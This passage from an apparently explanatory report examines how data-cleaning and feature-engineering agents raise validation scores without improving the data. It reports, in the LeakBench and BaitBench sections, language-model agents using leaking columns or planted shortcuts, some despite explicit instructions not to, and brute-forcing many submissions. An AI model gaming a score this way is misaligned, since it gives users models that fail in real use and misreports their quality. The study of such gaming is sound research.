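However, macro-F1 can rise without any change to the data. A classifier normally predicts the class with the highest estimated probability, but a lender who wants to catch more defaulters can lower the threshold for flagging someone to, say, a 30 per cent chance of default. On four imbalanced datasets, tuning this threshold raised macro-F1 by 0.035 and lowered accuracy by two to three points. The tuning worked equally well whichever model had supplied the cleaning reward. With the threshold tuned, the advantage of the TabPFN v2 reward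 shrank to 0.008, which was not significant. Berti-Equille did not repeat this check on the larger list, so part of the 0.029 may also come from the threshold. A higher macro-F1 after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the data are better, unless the comparison also tunes the threshold for the uncleaned table.

### Subgroups

Average accuracy can rise while one group of people does worse. Suppose 800 older and 200 younger people apply for loans, and all of them would repay. A model trained on the original data approves 80 per cent of each group. After it is retrained on the cleaned data, it approves 700 of the older applicants and 120 of the younger ones. Correct decisions rise from 800 to 820, but the approval rate for younger applicants falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

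Deleting incomplete rows can produce such a gap. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding or changing these rows can bias the sample. Guha and colleagues compared groups by sex, race or age and found that missing values were more common among the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. An agent that deletes incomplete rows from such a table removes a larger share of the disadvantaged group, about whom the model already has less information.

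Guha and colleagues measured how automated cleaning affected accuracy and fairness, using 26,400 models trained on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. One of their fairness measures, equal opportunity, compares how often a model gives the favourable prediction to people in each group who deserve it, as in the loan example. The table shows how often each kind of repair made a significant difference. Each experiment combines one dataset, group, model and cleaning method.

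| Repair | Accuracy better | Accuracy worse | Equal opportunity better | Equal opportunity worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 43.5% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| Outliers | 22.2% | 47.6% | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Wrong labels | 61.9% | 23.8% | 81.0% | 4.8% |

An agent that maximises accuracy would keep only the repairs that raise it, so the results for those repairs matter most. Filling missing values raised accuracy in 47 experiments, and equal opportunity got worse in 21 of those and better in 12. Repairing outliers raised accuracy in 42 experiments, and equal opportunity got worse in 28 of those and better in none. By contrast, correcting labels raised accuracy in 13 experiments, and equal opportunity got better in 10 of those and worse in none.

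Whether cleaning improves or worsens fairness also depends on how one defines fairness. Under predictive parity, the people a model selects should be equally likely to merit selection in each group. For example, approved borrowers from both groups should repay equally often. By that measure, filling in missing values improved fairness in 30.6 per cent of experiments and worsened it in 22.2 per cent. For groups defined by two attributes at once, such as black women compared with white men, filling in missing values also improved equal opportunity slightly more often than it worsened it. Many of the experiments share the same data, so the percentages are not the odds for a new dataset.

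A better choice of method often exists. Guha and colleagues looked at 40 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. But a search that scores methods only on accuracy ignores their effect on fairness, so it may not pick these methods.

### Confidence and other uses of the data

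Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. A prediction of "will repay" counts as correct whether the model gives it a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. A lender who sets interest rates by that probability needs it to match how often such borrowers repay. In Berti-Equille's results, uncleaned data gave the lowest average calibration error, 0.046, and the most accurate search gave 0.049. The gap is small, but choosing pipelines for accuracy did not improve calibration.

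More fundamentally, the score covers only one use of the table. Suppose customers who leave out their income default more often, and an agent fills those gaps with −999. A decision tree can separate the rows with negative incomes and learn that this group is risky. The model may then predict better than it would after careful imputation, but the average income calculated from the same table will be meaningless.

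Guha and colleagues found that filling gaps in columns of categories with a constant label improved fairness more often than filling them with the most common value, probably because the label lets a model recognise which rows had gaps. In their census data, occupation is blank for people under 18, so "not applicable" is the correct entry. But a model can learn from a false constant too, so high accuracy does not show whether the agent entered a truthful label or a false number.

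Some real improvements to the data don't raise the model's accuracy. In CleanML, merging different spellings of the same value, such as "CA" and "California", made no significant difference to the model in 88 per cent of experiments, but anyone counting customers by state needs that repair. An agent rewarded only for accuracy has no incentive to make it. The agent also isn't penalised for merging two values that should have stayed separate, as long as the model doesn't depend on them.

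Li and colleagues found that cleaning usually had a similar effect across their seven models, so results for one model carry over to others to some extent. Repairing outliers, however, helped nearest-neighbour models, which depend on distances between rows, in 52 per cent of experiments, but helped AdaBoost, a method based on decision trees, in only 12 per cent.

### Language-model agents that clean for a score

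*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* tested agents on three corrupted tables, which covered Titanic passengers, national meat consumption and hotel bookings. Each agent had a target F1 and could submit as many cleaned versions as its budget allowed, receiving a model's score after each attempt. The agents could not change the clean test rows, so deleting difficult rows could not make the test easier. Outside an experiment, users seldom have test rows that are known to be clean.

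The agents often found an error without finding the right repair. In the meat table, the researchers had given 11 landlocked countries implausibly high figures for fish consumption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the pattern, listed six landlocked countries, and multiplied every fish figure above 15 in those countries by 0.3, a factor with no basis in the data. Only two of the six, Afghanistan and Nepal, were among the 11 with planted errors, so the other nine kept their false figures, and any high figure in the other four countries on Claude's list was probably genuine. In the hotel table, the researchers had blanked 70 per cent of the entries for guests from Portugal in certain years. Except for one GPT-4o run, every agent that filled these gaps entered "Other" or made some other unsuitable repair, although Portugal was the most common country in the untouched year.

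Errors spread over many rows were even harder to detect. No agent noticed that every booking made in 2016 had ten days added to its lead time, the interval between booking and arrival. Each value looks normal on its own, so the error is visible only when someone compares one year with another.

The score seems to have encouraged guessing. The agents had instructions not to submit attempts blindly, but 85 per cent of the code that OpenAI's o3-mini ran was for creating another version to submit. The figure was about 62 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 29 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers call this a brute-force approach.

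They also reported each agent's highest score, measured on the same test rows that supplied the feedback. Luck can inflate such a score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 200 test rows, and each new version changes the model's prediction on 20 of them, with an even chance of making each one right or wrong. A version's accuracy then varies by about 2.2 percentage points through luck alone. If these changes in accuracy were independent, the best of 30 versions would be expected to gain about 4.6 points, even if none of them improved the data.

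This affects one of the study's main findings. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's budget from 200,000 to 2 million tokens, its best improvement rose from 3.7 to 8.9 per cent on the Titanic data and from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent on the hotel data. They suggest that the agent used the extra tokens to explore the data more thoroughly. But it could also submit more versions, and each extra submission can raise a run's highest score but never lower it. Telling whether the gains came from better cleaning or from luck would require testing on rows that played no part in the feedback.

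The agents available in late 2026 would probably find more of the planted errors than the models in the study, which date from 2024 and early 2025. These agents can also run much longer and submit many more versions, which makes a score from the feedback rows less reliable.

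## How do feature-engineering agents raise a score with unusable features?

Feature engineering means creating new columns, or features, from existing data. For example, a program might use a customer's past orders to calculate the average time between purchases. Agents that do this usually optimise the same score as many table-cleaning agents, which is the performance of a downstream model on validation rows. Because they add columns, they can also raise the score by choosing one that predicts the outcome very well in old records but won't be available when the model makes a real prediction.

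### Propose, retrain, keep

A feature-engineering agent repeatedly proposes a column, retrains the model with it, and keeps the column if the validation score rises. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023) introduced CAAFE, in which a language model reads a description of the dataset and writes the code for each new column. In one example, CAAFE raised the model's AUROC from 0.888 to 1.0 in two rounds. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A column that captures an exact rule behind the outcome could produce that gain legitimately, but so could a column that copies the outcome under another name, and the agent would keep either one.

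Newer systems follow the same pattern. In *KnowFeat* (2026), the agent explores the data by running code, then submits one column at a time to a program that accepts or rejects it. *The FM Agent* (2025) kept the model and its settings fixed, so any gain had to come from the columns. Over 53 rounds, the score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7981 while the number of columns grew from 1,097 to 1,734. Few users would check 637 extra columns one by one. Rahman and colleagues point out that feature engineering is not systematically evaluated on anything beyond downstream accuracy.

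### A feature that arrives too late

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, when a patient arrives, whether they will die during the stay. Its old records include how long each patient stayed, which is a strong predictor. Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Nonlinear Association of Length of Stay with In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease*, examined 249,507 hospital stays. The death rate was 13.00 per cent for stays of up to one day, 3.47 per cent for stays of four to six days, and 7.77 per cent for stays of 22 days or more. A feature-engineering loop would therefore keep length of stay, although nobody knows it on the day of arrival.

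Alkam and colleagues trained one model without length of stay, number of procedures and total charges, and another with all three. Including the three features raised AUROC from 0.780 to 0.828 and AUPRC from 0.180 to 0.329.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. Flagging more patients raises recall but usually lowers precision. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the death rate, which was 0.05 here.

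When deaths are rare, a leaking column raises AUPRC much more than AUROC. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model catches 100 of the deaths but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the survivors. Those 980 false alarms give it a precision of 9 per cent. If a leaking column cuts the false alarms to 2 per cent of survivors, precision rises to 34 per cent, and AUPRC rises with it. AUROC depends on the false-alarm rate, which has fallen by only eight percentage points.

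Alkam and colleagues made the comparison openly, to show how much a patient's course in hospital adds to the prognosis. But the final length of stay can't be used to predict death in hospital at any point, because the hospital learns it only when the patient leaves or dies, when the outcome is already known. Before then, a doctor knows only how long the stay has lasted so far.

Their first model may leak as well, since it relies on diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that used only such codes, taken from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from one American medical centre. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. Some of the strongest predictors were codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A less obvious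 one, for a superficial eye injury, ranked 17th in one model, perhaps because staff record minor problems when a patient is stable.

People made this mistake long before agents did. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same hospital stay, and 37 of them used these codes as features, although the database's documentation warns against it.

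### LeakBench: three sets of hospital records

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents choose such columns. Every task is to predict death in hospital, but the tasks differ in their data and in when the prediction is made.

| Data | Admissions | Death rate | Time of prediction | Columns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records from several hospitals | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
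| MIMIC-IV, one medical centre | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| MHFP, 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

An agent may use only columns whose values are known at the time of prediction. In the MIMIC-IV task, it may use a blood test from the first day but not the last blood test of the stay. In the synthetic records, the program generates the leaking columns from the outcome. Bao and colleagues matched the strength of the leak to an earlier study of real patients, in which such columns raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444.

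To measure the inflation, they trained each pipeline twice, with and without its leaking columns. On the synthetic data, a naive baseline's AUPRC fell from an apparent 0.45 to 0.27 without the leak. AUROC differed by only about 0.06 between leaking and leak-free models. On MIMIC-IV, leakage added 0.38 to AUPRC and 0.07 to AUROC. A developer who watched only AUROC would see a modest, believable improvement.

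The hospital would have to train a new model to get the 0.27. The model that scored 0.45 can't run at admission, because some of its inputs don't exist yet.

### Leakage without a language model

Bao and colleagues first tried forward selection, a simple procedure that doesn't use a language model. It starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that raises the validation score most, stopping when no remaining column raises it. It chose all three leaking columns in all ten runs on the synthetic data.

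The first leaking column entered at step 2.8 on average, so the procedure usually picked one or two legitimate columns before it. The procedure chose columns because they raised the score, whether or not they leaked. Selecting by AUPRC instead of AUROC did not keep the leaks out. AUPRC shows the inflation more clearly, but this also means that adding a leaking column raises the score more. The procedure again chose all three leaking columns in all ten runs, with the first entering at step 2.6 on average.

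Forward selection chose unavailable columns on both sets of real records too. A score that ignores timing is therefore enough to cause the problem.

### What the language models did

Unlike forward selection, a language model can read the column name "length of stay" and work out that nobody knows the value at admission. In the main experiment, each agent inspected the synthetic data by running Python code, then submitted its choice of columns and model. One prompt contained only the instruction to maximise AUROC. Another added that the agent must predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking column.

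| Model | Month (2026) | Told only to maximise AUROC | Also told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6-astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The two older models often did not follow the explicit instruction against leakage. When the August prompt also warned that a program would check for leakage, DeepSeek V3 still leaked in five of ten runs and GPT-4o in none. The two newer models followed the instruction every time, but without it they leaked as often as the older ones.

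Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak even without the instruction. It confirmed that the late columns raised AUROC, then left them out because nobody would know their values at admission. But three runs without a leak are statistically compatible with a true leak rate as high as 71 per cent, and even ten with a rate of 31 per cent. Bao and colleagues also ran Fable through a chat interface rather than the software they used for the other models. An earlier Claude model leaked in all four of its unconstrained runs, though on a different version of the task.

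In one early Claude run, the agent built new count features that included a leaking column. Checking the submission against a list of forbidden column names would have missed the leak.

### An incomplete objective or a broken instruction?

Bao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. When an agent told only to maximise AUROC uses information that would be unavailable at the time of prediction, it has done what the prompt asked, and the fault lies in the objective, which didn't specify that time. But if the prompt told the agent to predict at admission, using later information breaks an instruction. They consider only the second kind close to "specification gaming", where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. They make no claim about intent in either case.

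If the problem is an incomplete objective, the user can fix it by adding what is missing. In September, one added instruction took both newer models from ten leaks in ten runs to none. A better prompt won't be enough if agents ignore instructions, but the only evidence that they do comes from the August runs, for which Bao and colleagues have no full logs.

Still, the lack of a prediction time in the prompt doesn't excuse every choice in the unconstrained runs. An agent could have ruled out the final length of stay without knowing when the prediction was due, because that value is never available before the outcome. Fable's runs suggest that current models know enough to do this, though they may not apply that knowledge when including the feature would raise the score.

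The perfect record under the instruction also comes from an easy case. The leaking columns had plain names, and the agents only had to match them against a stated time, whereas real hospital tables are full of abbreviations and undated codes. Bao and colleagues changed the names in a small test with qwen2.5:14b, a model that runs on local computers. The model leaked in three of five usable runs with the original names, and in all five usable runs with neutral or misleading ones. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with the idea that a clear name helps an agent notice the problem.

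LeakBench has other limits. No independent clinicians have yet checked its rules or its labels for which columns are available, and Bao and colleagues call it an audit testbed, not a validated benchmark. They ran the hosted models only on the synthetic data, partly because they could not send patient records to outside companies. The September DeepSeek result comes from a second batch of runs, which allowed more steps, after many answers in the first batch were unreadable. The readable answers from the first batch showed the same pattern, with leaks in all three unconstrained runs and none of the eight constrained ones. The models, their interfaces and the test software all changed between August and September, so the table can't show that newer models follow instructions better in general.

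For the MHFP labels, Bao and colleagues treat a diagnosis as available at admission if the record marks it as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn against relying on this marker, because American coders assign it after they have coded the diagnosis. A tumour may be present on admission but not be discovered until the fourth day. If Chinese hospitals record the marker in a similar way, some of the columns labelled clean in LeakBench also leak.

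### Features made from the outcome

Length of stay leaks because the hospital doesn't know it until discharge. An agent can also cause target leakage by building a feature from the outcome column itself. Target encoding, a common technique, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the rows in that category. This is legitimate if the averages come only from other training rows. If the program computes them before it separates the test rows, each test row's feature is calculated partly from its own outcome.

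With two patients per postcode, for example, the average is at least 0.5 if the test patient died and at most 0.5 if they survived, so the column partly reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. With 50 patients per postcode, one patient's outcome moves the average by only 0.02.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect by adding a column of random categories to eight datasets. The column contained no information about the outcome, so any improvement from it was false. Encoding it before splitting the data raised AUROC on all eight datasets, by 2.42 percentage points on average. In a separate test with one type of model, the gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty.

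Other shortcuts that break the same rule did almost no harm. Filling gaps with medians computed from the whole table, including test rows, changed AUROC by −0.11 points, and rescaling with whole-table averages changed it by −0.01. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) similarly found that fitting such preparation steps on all the rows never raised AUROC by more than 0.005 across 2,047 datasets. Both studies used rows in no particular order, and the effect could be larger where the data drift over time. For a cleaning agent, imputing before the split is therefore a small risk compared with letting the outcome into a feature.

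Leakage is widespread in research done by people. Roth cites a running survey that had counted 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

### An agent that used the search's own records

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, came across both a misleading record and a target average in a working research project. They had 28,568 small programs, each of which combines several calls to language models to solve logic puzzles, and they wanted to know which designs work best. A language-model agent wrote code to extract features from the programs and fitted a model to predict their scores. It tried to maximise

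F = R² − λd

Here R² is the share of the variation in validation scores that the model explains, d is the number of features, and λ is a small penalty per feature.

In early runs the agent proposed two features that raised R² but contained no information about the programs' design. One was the round of the search that had produced each program. Programs in later rounds start from the best earlier ones, so they tend to score higher whatever their design. The other was the average training score for each combination of puzzle and difficulty, which mostly measures how hard the puzzle is. The penalty for extra features did not prevent these shortcuts. It may even favour them, because one powerful feature incurs a smaller penalty than several weak but informative ones.

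The puzzle averages came from training rows only, so they might have been acceptable in a model meant only to forecast scores on the same puzzles. They were unusable here because the researchers wanted to learn about design. A check on dates would flag length of stay but would not have flagged the averages.

Cadet and colleagues noticed both problems before they produced their final results. They removed the round numbers from the agent's data so that it could not use them. They banned the averages in the prompt, which works only if the agent obeys.

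### BaitBench: shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of obedience on a larger scale. It gave seven agents three types of artificial prediction task, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set and fails on a hidden one. All the prompts asked for a better score, and half also prohibited gains that depend on leakage, duplicated rows or overlap between the training and test sets. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution used a shortcut.

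Only some of the planted shortcuts concern data preparation:

| Shortcut | How it raises the public score | Link to data preparation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared entities | The agent averages the known outcomes of the same person or device | Direct: the average is an engineered feature | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicate rows | The agent copies the outcome of an almost identical training row | Partial: removing duplicates across the split would prevent it | 72.5% |
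| No real signal | The agent fits the public labels by repeated attempts | None: this is overfitting to a validation score | 16.3% |

In the shared-entity task, the ordinary features account for about 40 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and a fixed offset for each entity accounts for another 40 per cent. Each entity has four training rows and one public test row, so averaging the outcome over the four training rows recovers most of the offset. The hidden test set contains only new entities, which have no such average. A shop that expects the same customers to return could legitimately use this feature. As with the puzzle scores, whether the feature is usable depends on where the model will be used, which the basic prompt did not tell the agents.

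The judges found shortcuts in 57.1 per cent of runs. Excluding the no-signal task, the rate was 77.5 per cent, which is more relevant to data preparation. Across all tasks, rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that gap reflects effort, since Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In its other runs, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

The explicit rule lowered the average rate from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1 to 59.4 per cent, though that change could be chance. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

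The labels depend on the judges, who agreed with human reviewers on only 19 of 25 deliberately difficult cases. But the hidden test scores are consistent with the labels. On the two tasks with shared entities or near-duplicates, the typical error was about 1.0 higher on hidden rows than on public ones in the flagged runs, and about 0.01 higher in the other runs. The judges had seen those scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the labels are correct.

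These results seem to conflict with LeakBench, where one instruction stopped both September models from leaking. But the benchmarks used different models, and those in BaitBench are older than GPT-6-astra. The instructions also differed. "Predict at admission" gives the agent a fact to check each column against, while a general rule against leakage requires it to recognise each case itself. BaitBench's prompt also told agents to keep improving the score without stopping. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

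*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) offers some evidence that specific instructions help. Its agents chose their own validation rows from data in which the outcomes of neighbouring time periods partly overlap, so choosing rows at random leaks information about the validation outcomes into training. Of the 28 runs that chose at random, 26 overstated their eventual score by more than 0.2. Claude Sonnet chose at random in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. When the prompt required a gap between training and validation periods, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049.

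## How does penalising changes to the data's distribution work?

An instruction can rule out only the shortcuts that its writer thought of. A distributional penalty, also called a distributional regulariser, covers more ground. It charges a cleaning agent for moving the data's distribution away from a reference, whichever steps the agent took. The agent then tries to raise

penalised score = Q(cleaned data) − λ × d(cleaned data, reference data)

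Here Q is the quality score and d is a distance between two distributions. The weight λ sets how much Q must rise to offset one unit of distance. The reference can be the dirty data, the rows that pass every check, or an older, verified dataset. If the reference is the dirty data and λ is very large, the agent scores highest by changing nothing.

### A calculation by hand

A common choice for d is the Wasserstein distance. For two columns with the same number of values, it is the average gap between values when both columns are sorted and paired in order, smallest with smallest. For example, if an agent clips the ages 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 at 70, replacing any higher value with 70, four of the five pairs are equal and the last differs by 20, so the distance is 20 / 5 = 4 years.

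Filling a gap changes the number of values, so the calculation needs weights. Suppose the age of 90 is missing. Each of the four known ages has a quarter of the total weight before the agent fills the gap and a fifth afterwards, so a twentieth moves from each to the new value. If the agent enters the mean, 35, those four twentieths move 15, 5, 5 and 15 years, and the distance is 40 / 20 = 2 years. The table uses completeness as the quality score and sets λ at 0.01.

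| Entry in the gap | Distance from the known ages | Completeness | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35 (the mean) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 90 (the true age) | 11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| −999 | 206.8 | 1.00 | −1.07 |

With the penalty, filling in a missing age with −999 scores far below leaving it empty. But filling it in with the mean scores above filling in the true age of 90, because nobody in the reference data is close to 90.

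### Dasu and Loh's three criteria

Dasu and Loh (2012), in *Statistical Distortion*, observed that researchers judged cleaning by how many errors it removed and how much it cost, and ignored its effect on the distribution. They proposed a third criterion, statistical distortion, the distance between the data's distributions before and after cleaning. They worked with data from a telephone network, where engineers set alarms at particular loads. If cleaning shifts the distribution, those alarms may go off too often or too rarely.

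The three criteria conflict. In Dasu and Loh's illustration, an analyst with a fixed budget can fill every gap with the mean, which is cheap but creates a spike in the distribution. For the same money, the analyst could simulate realistic values for 40 per cent of the gaps, or remeasure 30 per cent and get exact values. Each of these options distorts the data less than the one before it but leaves more gaps.

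The experiment used 20,000 time series from antennas on mobile-phone masts, each with three measurements at up to 170 points in time. The researchers flagged missing values, outliers, and inconsistent values, such as a negative number in a column that can't be negative. They then drew 50 samples of 100 series and tried five cleaning strategies on each sample. Some strategies filled missing and inconsistent values with the mean of the cleaner series. Others used a standard statistical routine that estimates values from a model that assumes the data follow a bell curve. The table shows the percentage of the data with each kind of error.

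| Strategy | Missing | Inconsistent | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 15.8 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Model-based filling | 0.03 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| Model-based filling and clipping | 0.03 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Clipping | 15.8 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Mean filling | 0 | 0 | 16.8 |
| Mean filling and clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean filling and clipping together removed every flagged error. They also distorted the data less than model-based filling and clipping, which surprised Dasu and Loh. The model was based on a bell curve, but the measurements were highly skewed, so it produced new impossible values. Some were negative, and others exceeded 1 in a column that can only run from 0 to 1.

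This result is compatible with their warning about the spike, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far values move, and a spike in the middle of a column is never very far from the other values. In the example of the five ages, the distance was only 2 years. In a long column, filling the gaps with random draws from the known values would give a distance of almost zero. The experiment therefore shows that mean filling can beat a badly chosen model, but not that it preserves a distribution well. Dasu and Loh also could not check whether any filled value was right, because nobody knew the true readings. They treated each point in time as a separate item, so their distance did not measure whether a series still rose and fell in the right order.

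The number of outliers depended on which scale the analysts had chosen beforehand for one measurement. The table uses a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, they flagged 5.1 per cent of the data as outliers instead of 16.8, and clipping changed that measurement's highest values instead of its lowest. Analysts can't tell which scale is right from a count of errors removed.

Dasu and Loh cleaned the worst series first and measured cost as the share of the series they had cleaned. Cleaning the second half changed both the error score and the distortion relatively little.

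### Choosing the repair that distorts least

Dasu and Loh measured distortion after cleaning, whereas *Combining Quantitative and Logical Data Cleaning* (Prokoshyna, Szlichta and colleagues, 2015) uses distortion to choose the repairs. The method takes a set of rules and a reference dataset, and looks for a table that obeys the rules and is as close as possible to the reference. Because the rules are hard constraints, it needs no weight λ.

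In the paper's example, one rule requires rows with the same organisation to have latitudes within 0.01 degrees of each other. One row breaks this rule by placing the University of Toronto at latitude 40.46. Three trusted rows also mention the university, two with a latitude of 43.662892 and one with 43.66, and changing 40.46 to either value would satisfy the rule. Choosing 43.662892 changes the shares of the two latitudes from 2/3 and 1/3 to 3/4 and 1/4. This moves a twelfth of the weight by 0.002892 degrees, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.00024. Choosing 43.66 makes the shares equal, which moves a sixth of the weight and doubles the distance. The method therefore picks 43.662892 on latitude alone, and it makes the same choice when it also counts longitude.

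Prokoshyna and colleagues also require every change to be necessary, so that undoing any of them would break a rule. They prove that finding the least distorting repair of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof translates the problem of finding the repair with the fewest changes, which other researchers had already shown to be NP-hard, into one about distortion. Their algorithm therefore looks for a good repair, which may not be the least distorting one. It starts with a set of rows that obey all the rules, then repairs the remaining rows one at a time. For each row, it picks the candidate that leaves the table closest to the reference, and it never revisits a choice.

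On artificial data, the algorithm's repaired table was at a distance of 0.0041 from the correct table, compared with about 0.0038 for the best repair possible under the same conditions. On real data, distortion and correctness were only loosely linked. On a table of publications, 86.4 per cent of the algorithm's repairs were correct, compared with 83.9 per cent for an earlier method that did not consider distortion. Although most of the earlier method's repairs were correct, they left the table further from the reference than it was before cleaning (0.114 against 0.107). On a table of flight times, the earlier method did slightly better, with 83.2 per cent of its repairs correct against 82.0 per cent.

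Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, applied the same idea to rules about statistical independence. A hospital might expect a patient's postcode to add no information about recovery once the real causes of recovery are known. If the data still show a link between the two, it may come from recording errors or bias, and a model could learn it. OTClean changes the records to remove the link. It looks for the changes with the lowest transport cost, which is the total amount of change by a measure the user chooses.

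The penalty matters because independence is easy to achieve by destroying data. Pirhadi and colleagues point out that a program could copy one record over all the others. In one of their examples, four records have the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0) in two columns that should be independent. Copying one record over the rest would change at least three cells. Changing one of the (1, 0) records to (1, 1) would change only one cell, and the columns would be independent because each combination would appear once. A fixed rule can't treat two identical records differently, so OTClean learns probabilities. Here it would change a (1, 0) record to (1, 1) half of the time.

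However, replacing (0, 1) with (0, 0) also changes only one cell and satisfies the rule, because the second column then contains only 0s and a constant is independent of everything. In this example, the transport cost rules out the crudest degenerate repair but doesn't distinguish a sensible repair from one that removes all the information from a column.

Pirhadi and colleagues argue that in machine learning, individual records matter less than their overall distribution. That view is reasonable for a training set but would be a poor one for a hospital that also uses the records to treat patients, because OTClean chooses at random which of two identical patient records to change.

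### The penalty as one term in a reward

Berti-Equille's main reward for L2C-TFM includes a small distributional penalty:

R7 = 0.50 A + 0.35 r² + 0.15 Q − 0.05 W

As in R3, r is row retention, Q reflects completeness and the absence of duplicates, and W is the drift from the dirty table. A is now the accuracy of TabPFN v2. To compute W, the program divides each column's distance by that column's standard deviation and averages the results, so that ages and incomes count equally.

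Berti-Equille set the weights in advance and did not tune them. The weight on drift is small because TabPFN v2 rescales its inputs, which already compensates for moderate shifts. By Berti-Equille's figures, the drift term can lower the reward by at most 0.05, which a rise of ten percentage points in accuracy cancels. The term can therefore separate nearly tied pipelines, but it can't stop an agent that has found a large false gain in accuracy.

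Comparing one column at a time makes the penalty quick to compute, because the program only has to sort each column. Describing the state of the table, including the drift, takes a few milliseconds, while one run of TabPFN v2 takes about 0.3 seconds. Prokoshyna and colleagues compared several columns together, and their algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on a million rows until they ignored rare values. The drawback of comparing columns separately is that an agent could shuffle the incomes among all the customers and the drift would still be zero.

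The time-series cleaner *AegisTS* uses a penalty that would register the shuffling. The reward for each repair is

reward = μ₁ × smoothness − μ₂ × modification + μ₃ × fall in the error rate + μ₄ × gain of a simple downstream model

The modification term is the root mean square difference between the data before and after cleaning. It compares each reading with its replacement, so it measures changes to individual readings, not to their distribution. The smoothness term discourages spikes and jitter. An agent can raise the smoothness term by flattening real variation, and the modification term limits how much it can flatten.

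Nobody has shown that the modification term helps. In the paper's ablation study, the researchers removed the feedback from downstream models, the error rates or the two-level design to see what each contributed, but they never removed the smoothness or modification terms. Without the error rates, the difference between the repaired and the true readings rose sharply, even though both terms were still in the reward. The paper suggests that the agent had made subtle changes that suited the downstream model, in which case limiting the size of edits did not prevent gaming.

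The researchers also varied the weights. Raising the weight on smoothness made both the repairs and the downstream results worse, and they settled on 0.2. Raising the weight on modification had the same effect on a dataset from power transformers but little effect on one from heavy equipment. Their explanation is that a heavy penalty stops the agent from correcting real errors.

### The smoothing example with a penalty

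In the earlier example of a noisy sensor, the agent reduces roughness by multiplying every reading by w. It ends at w = 0, which turns every reading into zero. A penalty for changing the data's distribution can stop it at the right value of w.

The penalty is the squared Wasserstein distance between the smoothed and noisy readings, which averages the squares of the moves instead of the moves themselves. Multiplying every reading by w shrinks them all but keeps them in order, so each reading pairs with its own smoothed version and moves by 1 − w times its size. The readings have a variance of 2, so the penalty is 2(1 − w)². With a weight of 1, the agent minimises 2w² + 2(1 − w)².

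| w | Roughness | Penalty | Total | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The total is always twice the mean squared error, so the agent stops at w = 0.5, where the error is lowest, without seeing any true values. For any weight λ, the agent stops at w = λ / (1 + λ). A weight of 1 is right here only because the noise and the true values have the same variance. With the better sensor, whose noise variance is 0.25, the right weight would be 4.

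### Why the most accurate fillings shrink the variation

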